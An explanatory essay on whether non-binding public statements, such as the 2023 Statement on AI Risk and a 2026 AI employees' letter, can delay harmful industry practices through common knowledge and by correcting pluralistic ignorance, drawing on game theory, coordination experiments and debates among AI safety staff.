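# Can public warnings that bind no one delay harmful industry practices?

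## The claim and what would count as a delay

A non-binding statement is a public text that warns of a danger, and may ask for something, but does not commit its signatories to any conduct of their own. A prominent recent example is the *Statement on AI Risk*, released on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a Californian non-profit. It says in one sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which compete to build the most capable AI models, signed it without committing to build anything differently or more slowly.

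The organisers wrote that people found it hard to voice concern about the worst risks of AI, and that they wanted "to create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures shared the concern. Companies may be drifting towards the feared default, a harmful practice that few of them want, partly because each expects the others to adopt it first. By making it common knowledge that many people share the concern, a public warning might slow the drift even though it obliges nobody to stop.

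### From a warning to a later date

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which every student arrives knowing that the instructor, Peter, will be late. This is mutual knowledge, because everyone knows it, but each student may think she is the only one. Then somebody says aloud that Peter will be late again. This tells no one anything new about Peter, but each student now knows that the others know, that they know she knows, and so on without end, which makes the fact common knowledge. A student who wanted a coffee but didn't want to be the only one absent can now suggest that they all go. People rarely work through these levels one by one. According to the Harvard Gazette (2025), the psychologist Steven Pinker holds that people constantly, and mostly unconsciously, keep track of whether a fact has become common knowledge.

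Now put companies in place of the students. Imagine that five AI companies each let outside testers examine a new model for two months before release, and that each feels tempted to skip the wait. The safety staff at every company think that skipping it would be reckless, but no company knows whether its rivals' staff think so too. Each therefore assumes that a rival will soon drop the tests, and prepares to do the same. On the hopeful account, a public statement interrupts this in four steps:

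1. People whom the industry takes seriously name the danger in public.
2. Each company learns that its rivals know of the danger and take it seriously, and that the rivals know the same about it.
3. Each company expects more restraint from the others, or more trouble for itself if it goes ahead.
4. The feared default comes later than it would have, or not at all.

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement on the pace of AI development. Some signatories described parts of this chain in their comments, which the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved in *Pacing the Frontier*. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote that once people at the labs in China and the United States see that all the others want to slow down too, "that's when coordination becomes possible".

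The second step supports little more than the word "possible". A company that learns its rivals are worried might expect them to hold back and feel safe doing the same, or it might see a chance to overtake them. The "trouble" in the third step is a separate pressure from customers, staff, regulators and courts, and it could influence even a company that doesn't trust its rivals to hold back.

Some historical evidence suggests that beliefs alone can hold a technology back. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), a survey of technologies that people delayed or gave up, Matthijs Maas reports that nobody pursued mechanised sawmills in England for centuries because people widely but wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. This case supports only the last link, that investors who expect trouble may stay away for a very long time. The sawmill investors feared a ban, and a warning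 about a danger might not have frightened them as much.

A warning that succeeded in this way would also end up looking mistaken. In 1936 the sociologist Robert Merton called this a "suicidal prophecy"; the more common term now is "self-defeating prediction." Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, defines it as the opposite of a self-fulfilling prophecy: people believe something will happen, and by acting on that belief they make it untrue. If five companies keep outside testing because they read that it was about to disappear, a critic can later point out that it never did.

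### Warnings, requests and commitments

Some public texts about a danger contain only a warning, as the 2023 Statement does, while others also contain a request for someone to act. In March 2023, two months before the Statement, an open letter called for a six-month pause in AI development. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,200 AI company employees, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that becomes necessary. The blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the employees did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

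A commitment is a public promise about one's own conduct, whether or not anyone can enforce it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI developers signed voluntary commitments to publish safety frameworks for their most capable models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. American companies had made similar promises to the White House in 2023. Because those promises concerned the companies' own conduct, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) could turn them into a list of indicators for judging each company. Nobody could draw up such a list for the 2023 Statement, because its signatories promised nothing about their own conduct.

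Warnings and requests both count as non-binding statements, but the line between these and commitments can blur in practice. In the White House text, the companies firmly promise to "establish or join a forum" for shared safety standards, but agree only to "work toward" exchanging information about dangerous capabilities. A request can also come close to a commitment. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed the 2026 statement because it "helps establish common knowledge" about a possible need for coordination. He added in the same comment that he would like AI companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. That presumably includes his own company, but he expressed a wish and did not make a promise.

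Asking for less may attract more signers whose opinions matter to rivals. TIME noted in May 2023 that the March letter lacked the signatures of the most powerful people at the AI companies, and that critics had called its proposed pause implausible. The one-sentence Statement had those signatures. Two texts are weak evidence for a general rule, however. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the chief scientist of OpenAI signed the 2026 statement even though it included a request. But that request was addressed to a government, and granting it would not have interrupted their companies' work for even a day that summer.

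### How long is a delay?

Delay means the extra time before the first company adopts the practice, or before the practice becomes common, compared with what would have happened without the statement. The 2023 Statement fits this measure badly because it warns of extinction, which is an outcome and not something a company adopts on a given date. The imaginary case above is a better example because it concerns a practice, dropping outside tests.

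Suppose each of the five companies has a 10% chance of dropping the tests in any one year, independently of the others. The chance that all five keep the tests for the year is 0.9⁵, or 0.59, so the chance that at least one drops them is 41%. The average wait until the first company drops them is 1 divided by 0.41, or about 2.4 years, compared with ten years for a single company on its own. If a statement halves each company's yearly chance to 5%, the chance that at least one drops the tests falls to 23% a year and the average wait rises to 4.4 years, a delay of about two years.

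One company might instead be eager, with a 40% chance of starting the practice each year, and ignore the statement. If the other four respond as before, each falling from 10% to 5%, the average wait rises from 1.65 years to 1.96, a gain of less than four months. Even if those four gave up the idea for good, the wait would rise only to 2.5 years, because the eager company would still start the practice on its own. A statement that halved only the eager company's chance would produce a wait of 2.1 years, longer than one that halved only the chances of the other four.

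The least cautious company largely sets the date of first adoption, so a company missing from a list of signatories can matter more than those that appear on it. TIME noted that no Meta employee had signed the 2023 Statement, although many regarded the company's AI division as close to the cutting edge. This does not prove that Meta was the least cautious company. Even if no company starts out eager to adopt a practice, competition can make one eager. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote in his comment on the 2026 statement that competitive pressure by default rewards whoever will move fastest and accept the most risk.

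The outlook is better if what matters is when the practice becomes usual, say when three of the five companies have adopted it.

| Yearly chance of adopting | Average wait for the first company | Average wait for the third company |
|---|---|---|
| Five companies at 10% | 2.44 years | 7.9 years |
| Five companies at 5% | 4.42 years | 15.8 years |
| One at 40%, four at 10% | 1.65 years | 6.3 years |
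| One at 40%, four at 5% | 1.96 years | 12.0 years |

If one of the companies is eager to adopt the practice, a statement that delays the first adoption by four months delays the third by almost six years. This assumes that the companies decide independently, which is least believable when one of them has just skipped the tests and released its model two months early. If the others went back to their old 10% as soon as any rival moved, the delay before the third adoption would shrink to less than a year.

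Even a short delay can be worth having. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a technology that society cannot take back and that people learn about both by developing it and by waiting. Waiting postpones the benefits but preserves the option of halting if bad news arrives in the meantime. Four months of continued outside testing might be enough to find out what the tests were detecting.

### The missing comparison case

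All of these figures compare what happens with the warning to what happens without it, but we can observe only one of the two. Suppose none of the five companies has dropped its tests three years after a warning is published. If no company is eager, that would happen 21% of the time if the warning had no effect, and 46% of the time if it halved every company's chance. This result should therefore roughly double the odds that the warning worked, which is only weak evidence.

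A third possibility, which the quiet years support more, is that the practice is not yet profitable. Outside testers might find faults that would cost more to repair after release. In that case no company has a reason to drop them, and we should expect three quiet years with or without a warning. The same is true of any practice that is still too expensive or too unreliable to be worth adopting. Its absence is little evidence of restraint until somebody could profit from it.

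Biggs's test for self-fulfilling prophecies, which also applies to self-defeating ones, is whether a different belief would have led to a different outcome. Here, that means whether the companies would have adopted the practice if they had believed it harmless. Biggs doubts that the people involved can usually tell, and suggests experiments, natural experiments and statistical analysis of data collected over time. These methods are hard to apply to a handful of companies, and nobody can randomly assign some of them to remain unaware of a famous open letter.

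Maas's historical cases often leave it unclear why a technology declined or was dropped. He attributes the decline of electric cars in the United States after the 1900s to buyers coming to see petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring. But batteries also lagged far behind the combustion engine for most of the following century, which could explain the decline on its own. He attributes the end of nuclear-powered aircraft to concerns about risk and to costs, but does not say how much each contributed.

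Maas worries more about the opposite mistake. When a state gives up a promising technology, observers tend to assume that it was never viable and that the state would otherwise have raced for it. Abandoned projects also leave fewer traces than finished ones, so the record probably understates how often people held back. Maas is right that "it would never have worked" is too easy a verdict. But one of the conditions he associates with past restraint is a long development path with an uncertain payoff and no profitable uses along the way. In those cases, states that held back gave up the least, and people could most easily credit a warning for a decision that would have been made for financial reasons anyway.

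Better evidence would come from a practice that is already profitable somewhere. If a company declines a practice that a similar company profits from, or gives one up at a visible cost and mentions the warning in its internal records, poor returns no longer explain why that company doesn't use it. Researchers have collected little such evidence for AI. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) notes that most work on non-adoption looks at whether people use systems that already exist, and it names only two key empirical studies of why organisations decide against developing an AI system.

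## How a public statement creates common knowledge

For common knowledge to arise, a single event has to produce an endless chain of "everyone knows that everyone knows", although nobody can think infinitely many thoughts. The philosopher David Lewis showed how this could happen in his book *Convention* (1969). Imagine that somebody reads a warning about skipping outside tests to the heads of five AI companies in one room. In the version of Lewis's account that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, the reading has to meet three conditions:

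1. Everyone hears the warning.
2. Everyone who hears it can tell that all the others hear it too.
3. Everyone who hears it can draw the same conclusion from it, for example that the signatories think skipping the tests is dangerous.

The five company heads must also know that they share the same background information and standards of reasoning. The first then knows that the second heard the warning and drew the same conclusion. She also knows that the second has reached the same conclusion about the third, and so on. In Lewis's account, the five have reason to believe each of these things, even if they never think about them. He later called the term "common knowledge" unfortunate, because what becomes common in this way may be false.

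*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) gave common knowledge its first rigorous mathematical form. Its test starts with a list of every state the world might be in and links two states if at least one person cannot tell them apart. A fact is common knowledge if it holds in the actual state and in every state connected to it by a chain of these links. Economists later called an event "public" if it cannot happen without everyone knowing it has happened. All common knowledge in Aumann's sense follows from some public event.

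### What an announcement adds to what everyone knows

Logicians usually illustrate this with a puzzle about children with muddy foreheads, which the Stanford Encyclopedia retells with diners who have barbecue sauce on their faces. Cathy, Jennifer and Mark are all messy, and each can see the other two faces but not their own. The cook announces that at least one of them is messy and that he will keep ringing a bell until every messy diner has wiped their face. Nobody moves at the first two rings, but at the third, all three reach for a napkin.

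Cathy, Jennifer and Mark could each see two messy faces, so they all knew that at least one face was messy before the cook announced it. They also knew that the others knew, since Cathy, for example, could see that Jennifer was looking at Mark. But Cathy couldn't be sure that Jennifer knew that Mark knew. Cathy thought her own face might be clean. If it were, Jennifer would see only one messy face, Mark's, and might think her own was clean too. In that case, Jennifer would think that Mark saw no messy faces and might believe everyone was clean. The cook's announcement ruled out this possibility because all three heard it together.

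Three diners can have eight combinations of clean and messy faces, and without the announcement Aumann's path connects all of them. The announcement rules out some of these combinations, and each silence that follows rules out more.

| Event | Combinations left | What is common knowledge about the faces |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cook speaks | 8 | Nothing |
| The cook speaks | 7 | At least one is messy |
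| First ring, nobody moves | 4 | At least two are messy |
| Second ring, nobody moves | 1 | All three are messy |

If nobody reaches for a napkin after the first ring, everyone can infer that more than one diner is messy, because a single messy diner would have seen two clean faces and reached for a napkin at once. If nobody reaches for one after the second ring either, the same reasoning rules out exactly two messy diners. Without the cook's announcement, the diners would learn nothing from each other's inaction, however many times the bell rang.

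The puzzle depends on the diners trusting the cook, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Common Knowledge* point out. The diners must also see one another clearly and reason without mistakes. Companies meet all three conditions less well. If a company sees no rival skip its outside tests in the month after a warning, it learns a little, but its rivals might not have had a model ready.

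### Why private assurances can fail

The heads of the five companies could instead reassure one another in private. Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed that such private reassurance can fail no matter how many messages people exchange. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, two friends, Lizzi and Joanna, want to eat at whichever of two restaurants their favourite chef is working in that day. He is at A with probability 51% and at B with probability 49%, and only Lizzi finds out which. Meeting where he is cooking is worth 2 to each friend. Meeting at the wrong restaurant, or turning up alone at A, is worth 0. Turning up alone at B is worth −4, because the restaurant then refuses to cover the parking fee.

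If the chef is at B, Lizzi e-mails Joanna. Joanna's computer automatically confirms the e-mail, Lizzi's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until the network loses a message. Suppose it loses one message in a hundred, so that an average exchange runs to about 100 messages. Rubinstein proved that the two friends will still go to A every time:

1. If Joanna gets no e-mail, the chef is almost certainly at A, so she goes there.
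2. If Lizzi sends an e-mail and gets no confirmation, the network lost either her e-mail or Joanna's reply. The lost e-mail is slightly more likely, at 50.25%, because the network could lose a reply only if the e-mail had arrived. If it did lose the e-mail, Joanna is going to A. Going to B would therefore cost Lizzi about 1 on average, so she goes to A, although she knows the chef isn't there.
3. If Joanna gets the e-mail but hears nothing after her reply, it is again slightly more likely than not that Lizzi never got the reply. Lizzi would then go to A, so Joanna does too.

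The same argument applies to every later message. However long the exchange, whoever is waiting for the next confirmation thinks it more likely than not that her last message was lost.

The friends do better if they switch the confirmations off. Lizzi then expects no reply, so the lack of one doesn't make her doubt that Joanna got her e-mail. She sends a single e-mail and is 99% sure that Joanna has it. If Joanna goes to B whenever she gets an e-mail, Lizzi gets 1.94 on average by going to B and nothing by going to A.

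*Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) explains the difference using a weaker notion than common knowledge. A fact is common *p*-belief if everyone thinks it at least *p* likely, everyone thinks it at least *p* likely that everyone thinks so, and so on without end. Lizzi should go to B if she is at least two-thirds sure that Joanna will be there, because at that probability the possible gain of 2 balances the possible loss of 4. A single e-mail makes her 99% sure. With confirmations switched on, a friend whose last message has gone unanswered is slightly less than 50% sure that it arrived, which is below two-thirds, so the chain of beliefs stops there.

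Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, note that perfect coordination requires common knowledge. But a public warning doesn't have to achieve that. How confident a company needs to be depends on what it would lose by holding back alone. If that loss is nine times what it would gain from everyone holding back, it needs to be 90% sure that the others will hold back too. This applies only to an assurance game, in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the others to.

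### Signing together and being seen together

The political scientist Michael Chwe argues in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that public ceremonies help people coordinate because everyone present can see that everyone else is present too. In an earlier model of his, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether people coordinate can depend on who can see whom. Chwe's example is a revolt that people will join only if enough others do, but the model applies equally well to companies. Suppose companies A, B, C and D are each willing to keep outside testing if at least two of the others keep it. They talk in private, and everyone knows who talks to whom.

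Suppose first that the four companies talk in a ring, A with B, B with C, C with D, and D with A. A knows that B and D are willing, which makes three including A, and three should be enough. But A doesn't know whether C is willing. If C were unwilling, B would need both A and D, but wouldn't know whether D is willing, because the two never talk. A therefore can't rely on B, and drops the tests. The other three reason the same way, so all four drop the tests, even though each knows that enough companies are willing.

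If A talks to C instead of to D, there are still four conversations, but A, B and C all talk to one another. They have common knowledge that all three are willing, so they keep the tests. D, which now talks only to C, still drops the tests.

A public list of signatures puts every signatory in the position of A, B and C. While the organisers are collecting names, a signatory may know about only a few of the others. When the organisers publish the whole list at once, each signatory can see all the names and knows that the others can too. Names added a month later contribute less to this shared knowledge, since few people go back to a list they have already read, and nobody can be sure that their rivals did. A company that does not sign is like D, except that it can read the list. Meta could see who had signed the 2023 Statement, but the signatories learned nothing about what Meta thought.

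Press coverage reaches both signatories and absentees, and a rival who sees the story on a front page can assume that everyone else in the industry has seen it too. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* models something similar by adding a mediator who informs both players in the same way. The players can then settle on the riskier and more rewarding choice, as long as messages rarely fail, which would mean less than a third of the time with the restaurant payoffs.

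Many smaller public meetings may not create common knowledge across a whole group. Morris (2002) found in *Faulty Communication* that Rubinstein's problem persists when more than two players meet in public but never all together. If two of the five companies discuss outside testing at one conference and a different pair discusses it at the next, common knowledge among all five may never arise.

### How people behave in experiments

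In Rubinstein's argument, no finite number of confirmations helps. He admitted that this conflicts with how we would expect people to act, and an experiment on a similar problem suggests that the expectation is right. In *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge*, Thomas and colleagues (2014) studied choices that benefit a person only if a partner makes the matching choice. They ran four experiments with a total of 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*.

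The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* describes one version, in which participants played a baker deciding whether to make hot dog buns, a good idea only if the butcher was making hot dogs. The researchers varied what the baker knew about the butcher:

- With private knowledge, a messenger told the baker the day's hot dog price, and the baker had no idea whether the butcher had heard it. About 10% made the buns.
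- With shared knowledge, the baker also learned that the butcher had the price. In one variant the baker learned too that the butcher knew the baker had it, but the chain stopped there. In both variants just under half made the buns.
- With common knowledge, a loudspeaker announced the price to everyone. More participants took the risk than in the groups that relied on the messenger.

The extra level of knowledge in the longer variant seems to have made little difference. Thomas and colleagues conclude that people treat common knowledge as a separate category and don't reach it by counting levels. For companies, this means that private reassurance is more useful than Rubinstein's theory allows, but less useful than a public announcement.

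AI companies' circumstances differ greatly from the bakers', however. Nobody in the experiment had reason to dispute the price of hot dogs, and the baker gained nothing by letting the butcher down. De Freitas, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Common knowledge, coordination, and strategic mentalizing in human social life*, distinguish cooperation that benefits both sides from altruism, in which one side helps the other at its own expense. The experiment tested only the first kind, so it provides little evidence about what a company will do if it loses money by holding back even when all its rivals do the same.

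Steven Pinker, one of the experiment's authors, applies the idea to subjects including money, power and everyday life in his 2025 book *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows...*. He outlines these subjects in *From Game Theory to Gossip*. By contrast, the philosopher Harvey Lederman argues that people never have common knowledge and can coordinate without it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his argument. Alice and Bob are looking at a toy sailboat with a mast 300 cm tall. The argument concludes that they lack common knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 cm, even though they seem to have it. Human eyesight is approximate, so Alice must allow that the mast might look 299 cm tall to Bob. If it did, Bob would have to allow that it might look 298 cm tall to Alice, and so on down to 100 cm. Daniel Immerman replies that people can often rule out the values in between. For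 example, if Alice and Bob both knew that somebody had stolen every mast between 100 and 300 cm, this chain of reasoning could not start.

Lederman also explains why people coordinate after only a few messages. Rubinstein's proof assumes that both players' perfect rationality is common knowledge. If Lizzi thinks it likely enough that Joanna will go to B whether or not it makes sense, the two can meet there after a short exchange. This is a more realistic account of how people behave, and it doesn't much weaken the case for public warnings. A warning can still raise each company's confidence in the others to a useful level, even without strict common knowledge.

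### What exactly becomes common

Suppose that the heads of all five companies sign a text that says only that skipping outside tests is dangerous. What becomes common knowledge in the first place is that these people signed these words. A company deciding whether to keep its tests would like to know four further things:

- The danger exists.
- The other companies believe that it exists.
- The other companies care about it enough to give something up.
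- The other companies will hold back.

The text of the statement can at most make the danger and the companies' belief in it common knowledge, and the belief is easier to establish than the danger. Readers who think the signatures are sincere can conclude that the signatories believe in the danger. To conclude that the danger is real, they must also trust the signatories' judgement. An engineer who considers the warning alarmist learns that her rivals are worried, but she may still think they are wrong.

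Neither of the other two follows from belief. Someone can believe that smoking is dangerous and keep smoking, and a company head can believe that skipping tests is dangerous but decide that the lead over rivals is worth the risk. Even a company that cares a lot about the danger may skip tests if it expects the others to. Some readers will guess from the signatures that the companies mean to hold back, and they may be right. But on Lewis's account, a conclusion becomes common knowledge only if everyone can count on everyone else to draw it, and many readers will not draw this one. Similarly, the students who heard that the instructor would be late did not learn from this who would come for coffee.

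Vague wording further reduces what becomes common knowledge. The 2023 Statement gave no probability of extinction, so people who put the risk at 1% and at 30% could both sign it. Aumann proved that if two people start from the same probabilities and their current estimates are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal. Neeman (1993) showed in *A Note on Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs* that if the estimates are only common *p*-belief, they can differ by at most 1 − *p*, which is ten percentage points when *p* is 90%. If the two signatories remain 29 points apart, either they started from different probabilities or their estimates never came close to being common knowledge. The second explanation is plausible because signing the Statement did not reveal either person's estimate.

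Ambiguity has more practical consequences when the text concerns a company's conduct. Suppose all five companies sign a sentence opposing the release of models "without adequate testing". One company takes this to mean two months with outside testers, and another takes it to mean a week with its own staff. If each knows that the others might read it differently, the sentence creates common knowledge only that all five oppose releasing a model with no testing at all.

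If each company assumes that the others read the sentence as it does, the outcome could be worse than if nobody had published anything. For example, the stricter company expects its rival to wait two months, but the rival releases its model after a week, believing that it has complied. The stricter company concludes that the rival's signature was worthless and now has a reason to drop its own tests.

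Vague wording, like asking for less, may also attract more signatures, so drafters may have to trade signatures for precision. A company that tests for six weeks could sign a statement calling for "adequate" testing, but would have to refuse one calling for "two months with outside testers before release." With "adequate," as with the height of the mast, each reader can imagine another who takes the word a little less strictly, and that reader can imagine yet another. The precise wording leaves far fewer readings in between, much as the stolen masts did for Alice and Bob.

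## Correcting false beliefs about what others think

The diners in the barbecue puzzle could see one another's faces, so each was right about the others and lacked only knowledge of what the others knew. People in a company may be worse off, because they can be wrong about what their colleagues think. Suppose eight of the ten safety engineers at one of the five AI companies think skipping outside tests would be reckless. When their managers propose it at a meeting, nobody objects. Each of the eight keeps quiet to avoid looking obstructive, but she takes the others' silence as consent. She leaves thinking she is nearly alone, and will find it harder to object next time.

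Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group privately hold a view but wrongly think that most of the others do not. A public statement by the eight would correct this mistake and also create common knowledge. An anonymous poll, with the result sent privately to each engineer, would correct the mistake without creating common knowledge.

### One early voice

The economist Timur Kuran called behaviour like the engineers' "preference falsification" in his book *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). It occurs when people who fear disapproval publicly express a view that differs from their own. Kuran had earlier described the late Soviet regime as one that many people opposed while believing that others supported it.

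In his model, each person has a threshold, the amount of open dissent they need to see before they will join in. For example, ten employees of a company might all privately oppose dropping the tests. The boldest will speak even if no one else has, the next needs one earlier speaker, the next needs two, and so on up to the most timid, who needs nine. Once the boldest speaks, the second does too, then the third, until all ten have spoken.

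A second company could be identical except that its second employee needs two earlier speakers instead of one, so the thresholds run 0, 2, 2, 3 and on up to 9. The boldest employee speaks, nobody follows, and the protest ends. An outsider would conclude that the first company's staff are united and that the second has a lone crank, although all twenty people hold the same opinion. Nobody can see other people's thresholds, which is why Kuran thought such cascades would usually surprise people.

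Organisers can avoid the problem by collecting names in private and publishing them all at once. At the second company, each employee could agree to sign if enough others do. If all ten sign, each has nine companions, which is enough for even the most timid. Employees who would have left one colleague to speak alone can therefore produce a unanimous letter, if they trust the organiser to keep their names secret until it is published.

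### What happened when people learned the truth

Student drinking is a well-studied case. In 1993 the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller reported that Princeton students from all four years rated themselves as less comfortable with drinking on campus than both the average student and their own friends. Over a term, the men's attitudes moved towards the norm they had wrongly imagined, which made their belief less inaccurate.

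Schroeder and Prentice (1998), in *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students*, tested whether telling students about the mistake changed how much they drank. In their first week of classes, 452 new students attended discussions in their residential groups. Some groups heard about the earlier findings and discussed why students misjudge one another, while the others discussed making responsible personal decisions about alcohol. Four to six months later, 143 of the students answered a follow-up questionnaire. Those who had discussed the misjudgement reported an average of 3.10 drinks a week, compared with 5.05 for the rest.

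That is a large difference for a 20-minute conversation to make, but the evidence for it is weak. The result only just reached statistical significance (p = .05), and the researchers assigned whole residential groups to conditions but analysed students as individuals, which probably makes the result look more certain than it was. It is also unclear whether the discussion worked by correcting beliefs, because the gap between students' own comfort and their estimate of the average student's shrank equally in both conditions. Schroeder and Prentice suggest that the norm influenced students less once they learned that support for it wasn't universal.

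A larger experiment in Saudi Arabia gives better evidence. For *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh. The men came to a hotel in groups of about 30, each from one part of the city, and the average participant knew 15 of the others. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The researchers offered a prize for the best guess at how many others in the room had agreed, and about three-quarters of the men guessed too low.

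The researchers then showed a random half of the men the true figures for their session. Afterwards every man chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs. Among men who had not seen the figures, 23% chose the service, and the share was 9 percentage points higher among those who had. Three to five months later, the men who had seen the figures were also more likely to report that their wives had applied (about 16% against 6%) or interviewed (about 6% against 1%) for a job outside the home. The study was too small to detect a change in how many wives had such jobs.

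In a second experiment, a survey company offered about 300 women a choice between making calls from home and doing interviews in shopping malls for 20% more pay. It told some of them that 82% of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home. This raised the share choosing the mall from 18% to 33%, and the share who turned up for the work from 15% to 26%.

These results support part of the case for public warnings, because correcting a false belief changed the behaviour of the men in Riyadh without any common knowledge. The men saw the figures on their own phones, so they couldn't know which of their neighbours had seen them too. But the results don't test whether a public warning would have the same effect, since the men read an anonymous count of everyone in the room, whereas a warning shows only the people willing to sign it.

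The misjudgement also depends on the question. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* describes a later survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh, who also underestimated support for women working. When the researchers asked how mothers' jobs affect their families, the pattern was markedly different. Someone can believe that women should be allowed to work and still worry about the children, so a poll on the first question doesn't measure opinion on the second.

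Climate change is closer to the companies' problem, because each contributor pays and everyone shares the benefit. In 2021 and 2022, interviewers for the Gallup World Poll asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming. Worldwide, 69% said yes, but on average people guessed that only 43% of others in their country would. The average guess was too low in every country.

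Each extra percentage point in a person's guess of how many others would give went with a 0.46-point higher chance of being willing to give themselves. If the guess caused the willingness, closing the whole 26-point gap would raise willingness by about 12 points. But willingness must also affect the guesses to some extent, since generous people may assume that others resemble them. The estimate also relies on what respondents said they would pay, rather than on actual payments.

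### Do AI staff misjudge one another?

Some people who worry about AI say they have seen the same thing among politicians. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) recalls urging the other guests at a dinner with an elected official to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that future AI might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger worry, that AI would improve itself and wipe out humanity, perhaps starting within three years. Soares adds that members of Congress had privately praised his forthcoming book on the danger, but that none would yet endorse it publicly.

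He concedes he can't share details of such dinners, and some people have told him that officials just say what they think their supporters want to hear. If an official sounds alarmed in front of alarmed guests, that is weak evidence of what officials think.

Later in 2025, people who work on AI safety debated on an online forum whether staff at frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models, should speak out. Two writers urged employees who think the race between the companies is unacceptably dangerous to say so publicly, and to say they would prefer a ban. They argued that coordination was impossible while nobody knew how many others wanted it. One of them described friends at AI companies who agreed in private but feared losing their colleagues' respect, or even their jobs.

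A former employee of OpenAI and DeepMind supported them from experience, remembering "a vague miasma of fear" about talking publicly, though in hindsight there was often nothing concrete to fear. In this person's view, almost everyone in such a place watches what everyone else is watching, and very few act on their own beliefs. Kuran's model would predict much the same.

An Anthropic employee commented that a worldwide moratorium lasting decades would be much better than carrying on as now, though probably not the best policy. The employee would probably quit if large fractions of the staff at rival companies felt similarly and those companies were not bound to keep racing regardless, but did not think the staff there felt that way. If that belief is wrong, a statement from the rivals' staff could lead the employee to resign, but if it is right, there is no hidden agreement for a statement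 to reveal.

A safety researcher at Google DeepMind thought the main obstacle was disagreement. He wrote that a ban might be nice in theory, but that it was politically out of reach and governments would probably implement it badly. He added that many of his colleagues did not want one either, and that even if half of all safety staff called for a shutdown, outsiders would see only a divided profession. Other comments support his view. An OpenAI employee called dangerous superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity but opposed a pause, partly because it would deprive people of AI's benefits. Another participant had signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause but now considered it premature.

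He also objected that public statements by low-profile employees would either go unnoticed or annoy the company, and that senior managers might come to see safety researchers as troublemakers and stop listening to them. He preferred internal memos and comments in company-wide chat channels. These could correct false beliefs inside a company with less risk of alienating managers than a public letter. But rivals can't read them, so they do little to persuade a company that will hold back only if it expects the others to do the same.

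Soares answered in the thread that silence also does harm, because politicians take it to mean that the scientists have things under control. He thought that as few as 12 respected people speaking out inside one company would make the subject easier to raise there. The Princeton study lends this some support. If people follow a norm because it seems universal, a visible minority can weaken it without proving that most people agree with them.

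The debate also showed how hard it is to find wording that reveals agreement. One participant from a leading AI company wrote that racing to build superintelligence before knowing how to make it safe "seems really bad", and wished that "we could coordinate to not do that". Many readers applauded, and one took the comment to mean that the companies should not be racing now. The DeepMind researcher replied that someone who opposed any government ban could have written the same sentence.

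From outside, an employee who is afraid to speak looks like one who disagrees. A survey could distinguish them by asking staff what they think and what they believe their colleagues think, as the Saudi researchers did. Nobody appears to have published such a survey of staff at frontier developers. The *NLP Community Metasurvey* of 2022 is the nearest equivalent. It asked both kinds of question of researchers who study how computers process language, and they greatly overestimated how many of their peers believed that scaling up existing methods could solve practical problems. AI researchers can evidently misjudge one another's views, but the survey covered a whole academic field and predates ChatGPT, so it doesn't show whether engineers at OpenAI or Anthropic underestimate their colleagues' fears today.

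In Saudi Arabia, men who often discussed women's work with friends and relatives judged the general view almost correctly, while those who rarely discussed it misjudged it badly. AI safety staff discuss the dangers constantly, so they may know quite well what their immediate colleagues think. They probably know less about what people in other departments think, and less still about views at rival companies.

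### When the truth discourages

The mechanism depends on people underestimating how many others agree with them. In Riyadh, the true figures raised sign-ups for the job service from 21% to about 33% among men who had guessed too low. They made no difference among the other men, but this is weak evidence that correcting an overestimate doesn't reduce sign-ups, because with support at 87% hardly anyone could have overestimated it by much.

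AI staff could greatly overestimate how many of their colleagues support a pause. Suppose 40% of a company's employees would support one. If most of these supporters think only 20% would, an honest poll will encourage them. If they already think 40% would, they will learn nothing new from it. And if they have spent years among like-minded colleagues and think 70% would, they will learn that they are in a minority, and some who were about to speak may decide not to.

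A list of signatures can discourage people even when they do underestimate agreement, because it leaves out everyone who agrees but won't sign. The DeepMind researcher doubted that even 50 employees, out of thousands, would publicly ask for every company to be shut down, including their own. If 50 people at a company of 5,000 signed such a request, a colleague who had guessed that 20% of the staff agreed would see that only 1% had signed. She might lower her estimate, although the true figure could still be 40%, because she could no longer explain the others' silence by nobody having asked. Milder wording, like that of the July 2026 letter, which received more than 1,200 signatures, makes this less likely.

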